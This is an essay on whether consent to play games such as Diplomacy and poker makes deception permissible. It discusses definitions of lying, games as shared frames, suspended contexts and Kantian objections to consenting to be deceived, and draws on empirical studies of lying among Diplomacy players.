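# Lying in Games: Whether Consent to Play Permits Deception, and Why It May Permit Lies but Not Theft or Violence

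## Lies, games and the question of permission

Many games let players deceive one another. Poker players bluff about their cards, and players of the board game Diplomacy make promises they may not keep. Outside games, most people think there is something wrong with deceiving others, even if they disagree about what it is. The ethics of lying in games concerns whether agreeing to play gives the other players permission to deceive, what kind of permission that is, and why it does not extend to everything else a person might do to win.

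Diplomacy is a good first case because its players deceive each other in ordinary conversation. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), seven players draw lots for the seven Great Powers of pre-First World War Europe, and that draw is the only element of chance. A player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. All pieces are equally strong, so a lone army or fleet cannot dislodge another, and since nearly everyone starts with only three pieces, players soon need somebody else's help. They have half an hour before the first turn and a quarter of an hour before each later one to bargain, threaten and spread rumours, often in twos and threes in another room. They "may say anything they wish", and nothing they say or sign binds them. Each player then secretly writes an order for each of their pieces, all the players reveal their orders at once, and the orders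 take effect together.

Suppose that France (players call each other by their countries) promises England peace. In the spring she sails her fleet from Brest into the English Channel. England is alarmed, because a fleet in the Channel can go on to London, and he has just moved his own London fleet to the North Sea. France tells him she is heading for Belgium, which she can also reach from the Channel. He could protect London by ordering his fleet home, because two equal forces ordered to the same province block each other. But he believes her and sends the fleet elsewhere. When the players reveal their autumn orders, France takes London, and England cannot build new pieces there until he wins it back.

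Hardly anyone who plays the game would say that France has wronged England. In *How to Lie Diplomatically*, an article for a Diplomacy magazine, White recalls keeping every agreement with a friend for three game years and then breaking them all in a single move. The friend said that he wasn't angry and would have done the same. This is one anecdote, told by the betrayer, and plenty of players do mind. *The Ethics of Diplomacy*, a series on a player's blog, recalls that the box once carried the slogan "Destroying friendships since 1959". But a player can be miserable about a move, such as one that takes his queen at chess, without having a complaint against the person who made it. England lost only a position on a board. He knew that France might lie, and he was free to lie to her and may have been doing so.

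Suppose that while England is in the kitchen negotiating with Germany, France takes forty pounds from the wallet in England's coat. Everyone at the table would call that theft, and "we were playing Diplomacy" would be no defence. The money belongs to the player rather than the country he is playing, the loss outlasts the game, and the players never agreed to let each other take money from their wallets. It is less clear that the lack of agreement fully explains the difference between lying and theft, since players could adopt a house rule that allows taking money from wallets.

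### Deception, lies and assertions

To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief, with or without words. France could have deceived England by bending over the Belgian corner of the map where he was sure to notice, or by staying silent and letting him go on with a mistaken guess. An attempt counts as deception only if it succeeds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) points out. If England sees through France's act, she has only tried to deceive him.

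A lie is narrower. On the most widely accepted definition, a person lies when she makes a statement to someone else that she believes to be false, intending him to believe it. France's remark about Belgium meets this definition, since she had already settled on London. It would have been a lie even if England had disbelieved it and guarded London, because a lie need not succeed. The statement need not be false either. If France tells England that Germany is about to enter Denmark, thinking that she has made this up, she has lied even if Germany then does enter Denmark.

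Her promise of peace is harder to classify. If she meant it in the spring and changed her mind in the autumn, she broke a commitment but did not lie when she made it. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of how the AI program Cicero plays Diplomacy, distinguishes broken commitments from lies. In one of its examples, a player breaks a commitment and then lies to cover it up, apologising for having typed the order wrong.

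A misleading statement is one that the speaker believes to be true and uses to produce a false belief. France might have said, "Germany and I have talked about nothing but Belgium tonight." If that was true, she would not have lied, though her purpose and the result would have been the same. According to *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, some top players deceive on purpose but never say anything untrue. White also likes this method, but he is careless about where misleading ends and lying begins. In his example of merely withholding information, Austria knows of Germany's plan against Russia but tells Russia that Austria and Germany discussed only non-aggression. Austria knows this is false, so it is a lie on the usual definition.

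To assert something is to present it as true and to answer for its truth. In Diplomacy, after the players reveal their written orders, each reads them aloud while the others check them against the paper. If France read out "Belgium" from a slip that said "London", she would have to answer for it on the spot. Some philosophers have dropped the intention to deceive from the definition of lying and require an assertion instead. For them, whether France lied to England during the negotiations depends on whether she must also answer for what she said then.

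The last term, "pro tanto wrong", describes an act that there is some moral reason against, though other reasons may outweigh it. Suppose England has drunk too much to drive home, and France, who has hidden his car keys, tells him she hasn't seen them. There is a moral reason against her lie, but keeping a drunk driver off the road matters more. Winning a board game is a weak reason to wrong a friend, so the fun of winning could hardly outweigh a strong moral reason against her remark about Belgium. Yet the remark seems perfectly all right. Either there was never a moral reason against it, or something about the game removed a reason that would otherwise have applied.

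### What is wrong with deceiving people

England cannot see what France has written. He believes that her fleet is bound for Belgium because she told him so, and she told him in order to give him a reason to believe it. On one account, lying is wrong because the liar invites someone to trust her and betrays that trust in the same act. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan (1977) called lying "essentially a breach of faith", and Charles Fried (1978) thought of it as a promise that the speaker makes and breaks at the same moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several more versions. They all fit lies better than they fit other deception, because someone who plants a false clue does not ask anyone to take her word for anything. That may well be a merit, since, as *Lying, Deception and Kant* observes, even people who think lying is always wrong would let a woman under fire hang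 her hat some way off to draw the shots.

Another account holds that a lie wrongs the hearer by interfering with his reasoning. England studied the board and decided where to send his fleet, but he reasoned from a falsehood that France had chosen for him, so in a sense she made the decision. In Santa Clara University's summary of Kant, lies "rob others of their freedom to choose rationally". Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist, wrote of a right to liberty of judgement and defined a lie partly as a violation of that right. On his definition, nobody can lie to a person who has expressly consented to hear untruths. Most later philosophers have left such moral conditions out of the definition, but one can reject Grotius's definition and still think that the hearer can give up the right. The account covers false clues and misleading truths as well as lies. It is also compatible with the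 account based on trust, and Schmetkamp's *Was ist falsch an der Lüge* (2010) holds that a lie violates both autonomy and trust.

Shiffrin (2014), in *Speech Matters*, argues that everyone needs reliable channels of communication, because people can fulfil their duties to one another only if they understand one another. A liar misuses such a channel. She does wrong even if nobody ever catches her and her lie does not make communication break down, because she acts on a principle at odds with the conditions under which people can reason together. On this view, lying and deceiving are wrong for different reasons. People other than England also have a stake in whether France speaks truthfully, which makes it harder to defend France by appealing to England's agreement alone.

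### Games and shared frames

Discussions of what a game is usually start with the philosopher Bernard Suits. In *The Elements of Sport*, Suits (1973) defines playing a game as trying to bring about a specific state of affairs using only the means that the rules permit, where the rules exclude more efficient means and the players accept the rules just because doing so makes the activity possible. His shorter version is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A runner could reach the finish line sooner by cutting across the infield, and a boxer could keep his opponent down for a count of ten by shooting him, but neither would win that way.

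In Diplomacy the state of affairs is control of 18 supply centres, and the efficient way to reach it is to rearrange the pieces while the other players are out of the room. *The Ethics of Diplomacy* says there are plenty of stories of players who smuggled an extra unit onto the board and got away with it, and some players think that is fair. On Suits's definition, the smuggler may end up with 18 centres but cannot have won, since winning requires using only the permitted means, which include France's remark about Belgium.

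Birse (2025), in *Reconstituting Constitutive Rules*, finds an unresolved tension in Suits's method between three incompatible versions of conceptual analysis. Even if Birse is right, it is hard to explain permission without one element of Suits's definition, the players' knowing acceptance of the rules.

A shared frame is an understanding common to all parties that a game, a fiction or a performance is under way and that its rules govern what people say. Suits tells a story about a man who lacks one. Smith is travelling from A to C to hear a concert when someone in authority tells him that he may not go by way of B. The route is forbidden by a rule, although B is not dangerous. Smith can make no sense of this until another traveller realises that the officials must have taken him for a competitor in a race and were holding him to the rules of a game he did not know existed.

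All seven players in a game of Diplomacy have that understanding, and some organisers try to make sure everyone continues to share it. The *Rulebook* of webDiplomacy, an online site, allows friends to play together only in private games, and every player must know about the friendship before the game begins. In *Dishonest opponents*, the game designer Raph Koster describes entering a game as a step into mutual trust, where "even deception is codified" and each player trusts the others to use it only as the rules dictate.

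For that to work, players have to tell statements in the game from statements about it. A statement in the game is a move, like France's remark about Belgium. A statement about the game concerns the rules, the score, or whether play is under way, such as that a fleet can reach London from the Channel or that the time for negotiation is over. If France told a beginner that fleets cannot enter London, the other players would object, and she could not excuse herself by replying that players may say anything they wish. Some games consist largely of honest reports. Koster mentions Battleship, in which each player must truthfully tell the other whether a shot has hit.

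Some remarks are hard to classify as either moves in a game or statements about it. When a player apologises for a mistyped order, the apology is a move because he makes it to keep an ally, even though he seems to be commenting on the game by reporting a slip in the mechanics of play.

### The argument from consent

Asked to defend France, most players would say that England knew the rules. Written out in full, the defence goes something like this:

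1. England knew the rules of Diplomacy and freely agreed to play by them, as did everyone else at the table.
2. The rules allow players to lie to one another in negotiation.
3. So England consented to other players' lying to him in negotiation.
4. An act does not wrong a person who has consented to it.
5. So France's lie wrongs no one.

The case that Diplomacy's rules allow lies is stronger than their wording suggests. The rules let players say what they like and break their agreements, which is not quite the same as letting them state falsehoods. But in an example Renegade Game Studios uses to illustrate the rules of movement, a Russian player told Germany that he would leave Prussia, "but he lied", and the only consequence is that nobody's pieces move. Even White, who thinks constant lying is bad play, grants that the rules technically allow it.

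The problem is that "allow" can mean either that the rules permit an act or that the act is morally acceptable. A player who lies breaks no rule of Diplomacy, so her victory counts. She may still have treated someone badly, because people can write cruel rules. The philosopher Charles Taliaferro (2011), answering a reader's question about deceit in games, says that some games reward successful lying "but only in defined areas". He would think ill of a tennis player who faked a severe injury to make her opponent overconfident, although he doubts that any rule forbids it. So an act can be within the rules and still be open to moral criticism, and anyone who relies on the argument has to explain why France's lie is not such an act. The conclusion is also broader than the premises, which concern only the people at the table, whereas "no one" includes everybody else.

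There are three ways to defend France along these lines. The most direct is to argue that she didn't lie, because everyone knew that talk at the table was part of the play and so she never asserted that her fleet was going to Belgium. The second is to grant that she lied but argue that England, by sitting down to play, waived his claim against being deceived, much as a boxer waives his claim against being punched. The third, which lawyers call assumption of risk, doesn't require England to have consented to the lie itself. A defender can argue that he knowingly and voluntarily took the risk of being deceived, so it was fair to leave the loss with him when it happened.

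## Whether a false statement in a game is a lie

In *Thaddeus Speaks*, an article for a Diplomacy newsgroup, Black finds it misleading to describe Diplomacy as a game in which lying is allowed, as people often do. He thinks a false promise in Diplomacy is no more a lie than a fullback's run into the line without the ball in American football. The tackle who goes after the fullback has no cause to feel insulted. By sitting down to play, the seven Diplomacy players agree not to trust one another, and from then on their words "do not carry the same meaning that they do in ordinary life".

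The football comparison proves less than Black wants it to. On the usual definition a lie requires a statement, and the fullback makes none, so his run wouldn't be a lie even outside a game. The comparison therefore doesn't help us decide whether France lied when she explicitly told England that her fleet was going to Belgium. Black's remark about words is more promising. If talk during a game doesn't count as assertion, perhaps France asserted nothing and so told no lie.

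Three remarks make good test cases. An actor says on stage, "I am the Prince of Denmark." A poker player who doesn't hold the ace says, "I have the ace." France promises England she will leave London alone, though she has already decided to take it. A promise isn't quite a statement of fact, but anyone who makes one presents herself as meaning to keep it, and France knows this is false.

### How the definitions apply

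On the traditional definition, an actor playing a prince isn't lying when he says he is one, because he doesn't want anyone to believe it. But an actor can still lie on stage, as he would in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he delivers a line about his life being too short so that the audience will think he himself is dying.

Whether the poker player lies depends on her aim. If she falsely claims to hold the ace because she wants her opponent to believe her and fold, she lies. If she is only talking to confuse him and doesn't care which way he guesses, she doesn't lie. If she does hold the ace and says so hoping he won't believe her, she may deceive him, but she has told the truth. France clearly lies, because she needs England to believe her.

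To say that France didn't lie, then, one has to change the definition of lying. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, who thought of lying as a breach of faith, added the condition that a speaker asserts something only if she thinks the circumstances justify her hearer in thinking she believes it. In an example of Kant's, a thief grabs a man by the throat and asks where he keeps his money, and the man says he has none. Chisholm and Feehan say he hasn't lied, since he doesn't think the thief is justified in taking him at his word. The poker player could say the same, and so could France if everyone at the table thinks promises are worthless. The philosopher Thomas Carson objects that a notoriously dishonest person could then never lie to people he knows distrust him, which seems absurd.

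Other philosophers drop the intention to deceive from the definition of lying altogether, because of cases they call bald-faced lies. Suppose a student has cheated in an exam. The dean knows it, and the student knows that he knows, but he never punishes anyone who doesn't confess. So she tells him, "I didn't cheat." Most people would call that a lie, although she has no hope of fooling him. If they are right, something other than the intention to deceive makes it a lie. Carson, Don Fallis and Andreas Stokke each propose what that is, and each proposal implies something about talk in games.

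For Carson, a liar says something false that she doesn't believe, in a context where saying it warrants that it is true. She also must not think that she isn't warranting it. To warrant something is to promise or guarantee, openly or by implication, that it is true. The actor guarantees nothing, and neither does the poker player, since an opponent who took "I have the ace" as a guarantee would have misunderstood poker. France is harder to classify because she explicitly says "I promise". Diplomacy's rules let her break the promise, but that doesn't mean her words can't be a guarantee. Carson also ties warranting to inviting people to rely on what one says, and France certainly invites the other players to rely on her. Her defender can answer that when everyone knows promises aren't binding, saying "I promise" guarantees no more than it would on a stage. Carson's definition allows both readings,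 and the choice between them depends on what the players take a promise to be.

*What is Lying?* (Fallis 2009) bases its definition of lying on one of the norms that the philosopher Paul Grice thought people follow to make conversation work, which is not to say what you believe to be false. On this definition, you lie if you state something you believe to be false and you believe that this norm is in effect as you speak. A man who falsely tells a woman at a party that he is the Prince of Denmark is lying, but he isn't if he says it to her on stage because it is his line in a play. A wink can also suspend the norm for a single sentence, so Silvio lies when he falsely testifies in court that Tony was home with him at the time of a murder, but not when he tells a friend the same thing and winks.

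For a statement to be a lie, the norm against saying what one believes to be false has to be in effect as a norm of conversation. A strong reason to tell the truth isn't enough. Fallis imagines a homicidal maniac in the audience of an improvised show who threatens to shoot any performer who says something she believes to be false. The performers then have a strong reason to be truthful, but one who defied him still wouldn't be lying. A Diplomacy player may likewise have strong reasons to be truthful, such as the fear of losing an ally, without the norm being in effect.

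Fallis's definition depends on what the speaker believes, so France isn't lying if France believes the norm lapses whenever negotiations open, even if England is a beginner who takes every word seriously. Fallis notices a similar problem with adults who tell tall tales to small children. He suggests that anyone who thinks these tales are lies could ask instead whether the speaker believes that her audience believes the norm is in effect. On that version, France lies to the beginner and perhaps not to the veteran, which seems about right.

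Fallis later changed the definition because of cases like Mark Antony's "Brutus is an honourable man". Antony doesn't believe this, and the norm is in effect, but he means the crowd to understand the opposite, so he isn't lying. In one of the new versions, you lie if you say something you believe to be false and intend to communicate something false by it. France is lying under this version, because France intends to communicate that London is safe.

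According to Stokke, to assert something is to say it and thereby propose that it become common ground, which means that everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation and believes that the others do too. To lie is to assert something you believe to be false. On this view the student in the dean's office lies, although neither she nor the dean believes what she says. France seems to lie too, because once she has promised to leave London alone, she and England can go on to discuss where his fleet would be more useful. It is less clear that the poker player proposes anything, since she and her opponent can play the hand without agreeing on what she holds.

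Jokes and plays have something like a common ground too, as an audience has to keep in mind that Hamlet's father is dead. Stokke calls this kind unofficial because people use it for entertainment and then drop it. He counts only proposals to change the official common ground as assertions. Diplomacy players also drop theirs at the end of the evening, which makes it look unofficial, but until then the whole game depends on it. Keiser (2020), in *The Limits of Acceptance*, argues that Stokke's verdicts depend on two terms that he leaves unclear, "assertion" and "official common ground". She considers several possible marks of assertion, such as whether the speaker wants the audience to believe what she says, or whether people can afterwards take it for granted without surprising anyone. She finds that none of them supports his verdicts in disputed cases, though she allows that there may be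 a better test.

One of those disputed cases resembles the private conversations that Diplomacy players often have. In a deserted car park, a source tells a journalist something false about the Attorney-General, adding that he will say it only once and will deny it if the journalist ever repeats it. Fallis thinks the source is lying even though he refuses to let his claim become common ground. Stokke agrees that it is a lie but thinks the source does accept the claim for the purposes of the conversation.

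Harris (2020), in *Intentionalism and bald-faced lies*, denies that the cheating student asserts anything. Even if the dean told her that they both knew her denial was false, she would still avoid punishment, because his policy depends only on whether she confesses. Harris thinks such denials, like marriage vows, are conventional acts, which exist and have effects only because of an institution's rules. To assert something, by contrast, he thinks you must intend the hearer to believe it, partly by letting him see that intention.

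Games contain acts of both kinds. In the card game Cheat, a player lays some cards face down and announces "three queens", whatever the cards are. The rules require an announcement, and it counts as her turn even if nobody believes it. The rules of Diplomacy, by contrast, give France's promise no effect, so it can help France only by changing what England believes. On Harris's account, that makes the promise an assertion, and "I have the ace" is one too if the poker player hopes to persuade anybody.

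### Suspended contexts

Shiffrin also thinks people can lie without meaning to deceive, but she asks whether the setting is morally justified as well as how people understand it. Listeners may normally presume that speakers say what they believe. In a "justified suspended context", there is a good reason for that presumption not to hold, so a false statement isn't a lie.

Shiffrin's mildest example is etiquette. In *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech* (2019), a reply to critics of her book, she says that what people tell a guest, or someone who has just shared their own work, is meant at first to make a vulnerable person feel welcome and only later to convey detailed information. Someone who can't tell whether the pleasantries are over can ask.

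A worthwhile purpose doesn't always make it permissible to lie. Shiffrin denies that psychological experiments are a suspended context in which researchers may lie to their subjects, because she thinks universities have a special duty to uphold reliable ways of sharing knowledge. When a murderer comes to the door asking where his victim is, a false answer is justified because the truth would make the speaker complicit in the crime, not merely because the murderer has no right to know. The suspension therefore extends only as far as the reason for it. Scanlon (2017), in *Thinkers, Lies, and Freedom of Speech*, quotes a line from her book saying that the context is suspended "with respect to that information". The speaker may send the murderer the wrong way but may not win his confidence with an elaborate story about being on his side.

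False statements in Diplomacy are easy to defend in these terms. The game couldn't exist if players weren't free to misrepresent their plans, it is worth having, and everyone at the table knows what the talk is for. This defense is closer to the one for polite falsehoods than to the one for lying to murderers, because nobody in the game has done anything wrong. But it justifies only the falsehoods that the game needs.

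Two of Shiffrin's critics, Kate Greasley and Christopher Mills, doubt that the boundaries of suspended contexts are sharp enough. Shiffrin replies that once we see what justifies a boundary, we can see that it has limits, even if we can't say exactly where they fall, and that people can clear up particular doubts by asking. Asking helps less in Diplomacy, because if England asks France whether she is being serious, she can lie about that too, unless both players understand that he has stepped outside the game to ask. *Is Sincerity the First Virtue of Social Institutions?* (2019) questions whether the framework suits institutions such as the police and universities at all. It may suit board games better, since a board game has a beginning, an end and a fixed list of players.

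In a 2015 review of Shiffrin's book, Robert Mark Simpson objects that she makes too much of lies to murderers. He suggests saying instead that we have pro tanto reasons not to trick them, which an emergency can outweigh. This is an appealing view of lying to a murderer at the door, but it doesn't help the Diplomacy player playing France, who has only the fun of winning to weigh against a reason not to lie. The Diplomacy player therefore needs a suspended context more than the person who lies to the murderer does.

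Even if she has one, it may not be enough, because Shiffrin thinks lying and deceiving are wrong for different reasons. A lie is wrong because it presents as true something the speaker doesn't believe, and this applies even to what she calls a pure lie, which neither deceives anyone nor aims to. The wrong of deceiving concerns what the listener ends up believing. Silence can deceive, and a listener can mislead himself by reasoning badly, so one has to ask in each case how far the speaker was responsible for the accuracy of the listener's beliefs and how far the listener was.

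If the context is suspended, then France did not lie, but she may still have wronged England by deliberately giving him a false belief. Her defender also has to show that, in this game, England was responsible for guarding against false beliefs. Black thinks so, since he says it is the tackle's task to see through the fake if he can.

### How far Diplomacy players believe each other

France's lie works only if England believes it. If he listened to her as an audience listens to Hamlet, she would have no reason to tell it. So it matters how much Diplomacy players believe one another.

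*It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) records twelve online games, in which players exchanged 17,289 messages. The players ranged from committed beginners to some of the top-ranked in the hobby. They negotiated through a bot on the chat platform Discord, which held back each message until the sender had marked it as truthful or as a lie. The recipient then marked whether they thought it was a lie. The researchers told the players that someone who lies typically says what they know to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener. Everyone who finished a game got at least $40, with $24 for winning and $10 for the most successful lies.

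In the nine games that the researchers used to train lie-detecting software, senders marked only 591 of 13,132 messages as lies, or 4.5 per cent. Recipients suspected 566, but not necessarily the same ones. In the two games set aside for testing, recipients caught only 42 of 207 lies, about one in five, and the best software caught 38. The paper also reports that humans spot 93.9 per cent of lies, but its own counts rule this out. Players were better at catching lies about something specific, such as a promise to support a particular move, and lies they could check with somebody else. They tended to miss lies in long apologies and promises of lasting alliance.

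The figures are rough because players had to choose between "truth" and "lie", and had to mark a long message as a lie if any part of it was. The prize for successful lies could also have tempted them to label too many messages as lies, though the researchers watched for this and found nobody abusing the system. The labelling does not count against Black either, since the players were using the researchers' definition.

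Diplomacy players mostly tell the truth and believe each other. They have to, because a player whom nobody believes can't arrange an attack with an ally. One wouldn't expect this pattern if the players had stopped making assertions. Poker players don't need to arrange anything with their opponents, so they can safely ignore what anyone says about an ace. It is therefore much easier to argue that nobody asserts anything in poker than in Diplomacy, where lies work, as they do elsewhere, because most of what people say is true.

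France's defender could reply that perhaps England doesn't trust France. He may have worked out from the board that Belgium would suit her, and be treating her words as further evidence. Alan Strudler distinguishes being credible from being trustworthy in discussing Kant's thief, who may believe his victim because the victim is frightened, without trusting him. If lying requires a breach of faith, and England never put any faith in France, then she didn't lie to him.

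Some of England's beliefs may well be like that. But players also explicitly ask for trust. In one exchange that Peskov and colleagues reproduce, Italy tells a suspicious Germany that he is being honest because he sincerely thought of them as partners, and later that he has a reputation in the hobby for sincerity. Italy had marked both messages as lies, and Germany marked both as true. In the researchers' statistical analysis, messages containing words such as "sincerely" and "frankly" were more likely to be lies. Italy was asking Germany to take his word rather than work out Italy's interests from the board, and he backed his word with the reputation he claimed as a Diplomacy player, not as the country he was playing.

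In another game, the player running Germany won Austria's trust with a made-up story about having been a Boy Scout in Maine. Players may say anything they wish, so the story broke no rule. But the game hardly depends on players being free to make up stories about their childhoods, and a suspended context that covers plans and alliances might well not cover those stories.

### Whether it would help if France had not lied

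Even if France asserted nothing, as her defender argues, she still deceived England. If she had bent over the Belgian corner of the map for him to notice, she would have deceived him without words. Players think of the remark and the gesture as the same sort of trick, so it would be strange for the two to need separate defences. *The Moral Poker Face*, a paper on the ethics of bluffing, treats bluffing as a kind of deception and holds that everyday life differs from poker because people in everyday life don't know that bluffing is part of the game. That explanation covers both tricks equally well and doesn't need a definition of lying. Harris suggests more generally that moral philosophers may be able to draw all the distinctions they need with a broader concept of dishonesty.

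It would help France if lying were much worse than other deception, as Augustine, Aquinas and Kant thought. Cohen and Zultan (2021), in *The Deceiving Game*, call this the classical view, and they tested some of its assumptions in an experiment where people could earn money by deceiving others. A computer picks one of two urns. The blue urn holds three blue balls and two orange ones, and the orange urn holds three orange and two blue. An investor with 100 points decides how many to stake on a project, which returns 250 per cent if the computer picked the blue urn and nothing if it picked the orange. A consultant sees three balls from the urn, always including at least one of each colour, and then sends the investor a signal. Her pay equals whatever he stakes. So even when she sees two orange balls, which make the orange urn twice as likely as the blue, she earns more if he thinks she saw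 two blue.

The consultants differed only in how they could do this. Some had to lie, by saying "I saw two blue balls". Others could say "I saw blue", which was always true but misleading. The rest could place a small bet on the blue urn, knowing that the investor would see it. In the first experiment, with 139 economics students, 31 of 48 chose to deceive by lying (65 per cent), 24 of 47 by the misleading truth (51 per cent) and 25 of 44 by the bet (57 per cent). These differences could easily be due to chance, but they don't suggest that people are more reluctant to lie than to deceive in other ways. Investors didn't trust explicit statements more, either. A signal for blue raised the average stake by 30.5 points when it was "I saw two blue balls", 39.3 when it was "I saw blue" and 30.7 when it was a bet, and again the differences weren't significant. A second experiment, in which 168 people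 played ten rounds in each role, gave much the same results.

Cohen and Zultan conclude that their findings cast doubt on two common arguments for the classical view. If lying is worse because it betrays more trust, investors should have relied more on plain statements. If it is worse because it takes more malice, fewer consultants should have been willing to lie. They don't claim to have refuted the view.

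They were right not to, because they measured what people did for money and didn't ask anybody what was morally wrong. The stakes show how likely the investors thought a signal was to be accurate, which may be only the kind of credibility that Strudler's thief finds in his victim. Cohen and Zultan answer that the willingness to risk money on someone's word combines every kind of trust. That willingness is a fair measure of how exposed the investor is, but it doesn't bear on Shiffrin's reason for thinking lies distinctively wrong, which concerns the misuse of speech and doesn't depend on how much anybody relied on it. The experiment does make it harder to believe that England would trust France much more if she had misled him without lying.

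Another possible objection is that the participants may have seen the experiment as a game like poker, in which deception is fine. Cohen and Zultan reply that if they had, consultants would have sent whichever signal paid best regardless of the balls, and investors would have ignored them, and neither happened. They also point out that the person deceived loses real money, but that can't distinguish the experiment from poker played for money. Their better reply is that people can waive the norm against deception in particular situations, but nothing in the instructions hinted that anyone had.

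## Whether a person can consent to be deceived

Even if France lied to England, she can say that he consented to being deceived when he sat down to play. In *Deception and Consent*, Dougherty describes this kind of consent as giving up a right and so releasing someone else from a duty. A hairdresser may cut a customer's hair because the customer has asked her to, but she would wrong a stranger by cutting his hair while he slept on a train.

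In *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625, Book III), Grotius explains how a hearer can give up the right to liberty of judgement, which he thinks a lie violates. He holds that people tacitly agree to this right whenever they talk to one another. A hearer gives it up most clearly when the speaker announces that she is going to say something false and the hearer allows it. But Grotius also accepts tacit consent, and he excuses a speaker who can be sure that the hearer won't mind afterwards. His example is Arria, a Roman who told her sick husband that their dead son was alive.

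France's promise of peace is harder to defend this way than her remark about Belgium. Grotius allows people to tell an enemy falsehoods but not to make him false promises, because a promise gives the hearer a new right. So whatever England gave up at the start of the evening, France may have given him a new right when she promised to leave London alone. Her defender has to answer that the players agreed in advance that promises would give nobody any rights. France can use this answer, though Grotius's generals couldn't have, because under the rules of Diplomacy nothing that players say binds them.

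### The Kantian objection

Consenting to deception is odd because, as Um (2024) points out in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, deception usually fails if the person knows about it in advance. A doctor, by contrast, can still take a biopsy from a patient who knows everything about it beforehand.

The Kantian philosophers Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard think deceiving people is wrong because they can't consent to it. In *Between Consenting Adults* (1985), O'Neill argues that we use someone merely as a means if we act on a plan that he couldn't possibly consent to, even if he wouldn't mind it. A deceiver hides her real plan from her victim, so he has no chance to accept or refuse it. If he finds out, he can refuse or play along, but then the plan no longer deceives him.

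Korsgaard, in *The Right to Lie* (1986), imagines a borrower who falsely promises to pay back a loan. If the lender knows the promise is false but wants her to have the money anyway, he hasn't consented to being deceived, because she hasn't deceived him. If he tells her to forget the promise and take the money, he is giving her a handout. If he keeps quiet and hands it over, he is only pretending to accept the promise.

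Applied to France's remark about Belgium, the argument goes like this:

1. England's consent to an act is valid only if he knows what he is consenting to.
2. To know that he is consenting to this lie, he has to know that the remark about Belgium is false.
3. If he knows that it is false, it can't deceive him.
4. So he can't validly consent to being deceived by it.

A person has to know something about what he is consenting to, but he can validly consent without knowing every fact about it, including some facts he would care about. Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, give the example of someone who lets a friend pierce her ears, and who has consented whether the friend uses a piercing gun or a hollow needle. They also discuss a woman who lets a friend store antique skis in her basement when neither of them knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin. She would have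 refused if she had known, but it is hard to believe that she never consented.

A Kantian can reply that the falsity of France's remark is what makes it a lie, and so is not a detail like the type of needle. That is right if England has to consent to this particular lie. But if he only has to consent to an evening in which people will lie to him, the falsity of any particular remark starts to look much more like the type of needle.

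Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, restates the Kantian argument with an example about the weather. It is raining, and a speaker asks the hearer's permission to lie about whether it is raining. He agrees, and she tells him it is dry. He has no reason to believe her, because she has asked to lie about exactly this. Strudler accepts that consent is self-defeating in a case like this but thinks the problem comes from asking permission to lie about a single proposition.

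### Whether permission would empty the conversation

Sherwood's *A Lie Is a Lie* (2021) is about business, but its version of the objection would also apply to Diplomacy. Zach is selling a packaging machine to Abe, who wants a discount. Zach says that other customers are interested and that his boss won't allow discounts. In fact nobody else has enquired, and his boss would almost give the machine away. Someone might defend Zach by saying that negotiators tacitly consent to lies of this kind. Sherwood replies that if everyone has really accepted something tacitly, saying it aloud should make no difference. He then imagines Zach telling Abe that other customers are interested, although this may not be the case, and that the boss won't allow a discount, although perhaps she will, which gives Abe no information.

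Sherwood concludes that Zach can't really believe there is a tacit agreement. If Zach did, he would expect Abe to ignore him and would have no reason to lie. He more likely lies because he hopes Abe will believe him.

Sherwood thinks that limiting the permission to certain subjects doesn't help. Suppose a used-car salesman and his customer have agreed that the salesman may lie about the air conditioning but never about the brakes. They can still usefully discuss the brakes, but discussing the air conditioning would be pointless, since nothing the salesman said about it would have to be true.

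Sherwood overlooks the possibility that a speaker, like France, has permission to lie and still hopes to be believed. Diplomacy's rulebook explicitly permits lying, and the players still work hard to persuade one another. Sherwood could answer that anyone who has read the rules can mentally add "this may not be true" to every remark. But this does no harm, because one could add the same words to almost anything anybody says. Zach's disclaimers, by contrast, make his remarks useless because they give Abe no idea how likely the remarks are to be false.

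### One lie among ten statements

Strudler replies to both objections that a person can consent to a lie without knowing which statement it will be. He imagines asking someone for permission to tell her one lie in the next five minutes, during which he will say quite a few things. She can agree, and he can still deceive her.

Suppose France is going to make ten statements about the board, each of which England would otherwise think as likely to be true as false. She tells him that exactly one will be false, and he agrees to hear all ten. If he has no idea which one is false, he should be 90 per cent confident in each statement, including the false one. So he has learned a good deal from her. He doesn't fully believe the false statement, but few people are more than 90 per cent confident in most of what they hear.

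He does have to be careful when combining the statements. If his plan depends on three of them, the chance that all three are true is only 70 per cent, and if it depends on all ten, it is certain to fail. He can rationally be confident in each statement while knowing that they aren't all true. A careful author is in much the same position when she believes every sentence in her book but expects a mistake somewhere.

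By the same sum, Sherwood would be right if five of the ten statements were false. England would then be 50 per cent confident in each, as he was before France spoke, so he would learn nothing. If all ten were false, he could learn a lot by believing the opposite of whatever she said. So permission to lie makes a conversation uninformative only if people lie about half the time, or if nobody has any idea how often they lie. In the online Diplomacy games that Peskov and colleagues recorded, players lied far less often than half the time.

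But France wouldn't pick her lie at random. Suppose England can see that she has most to gain from lying about Belgium, and he thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that her statement about Belgium is the false one. Then he should be only 45 per cent confident that she is going to Belgium, and about 95 per cent confident in each of her other nine statements. The lie will probably fail, and it will only make her true statements more credible. To deceive him, she has to lie about something where he can't easily see what she would gain.

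Sherwood considers a similar case while discussing lies told in self-defence. He grants that you might know someone is lying to you without knowing which of her statements are lies, but he doubts that you would then put much trust in anything she said. This is a reasonable guess about a suspicious customer, but it doesn't fit Diplomacy, where the players know that some of what they hear is false and, in those recorded games, still missed most of the lies.

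A Kantian could make the narrower claim that England has agreed to hear lies in general but can't refuse the remark about Belgium when France makes it. That is true, but a patient under anaesthetic can't refuse each cut either. He consented earlier, when he could refuse, and the surgeon may rely on that consent as long as she keeps to the operation he agreed to.

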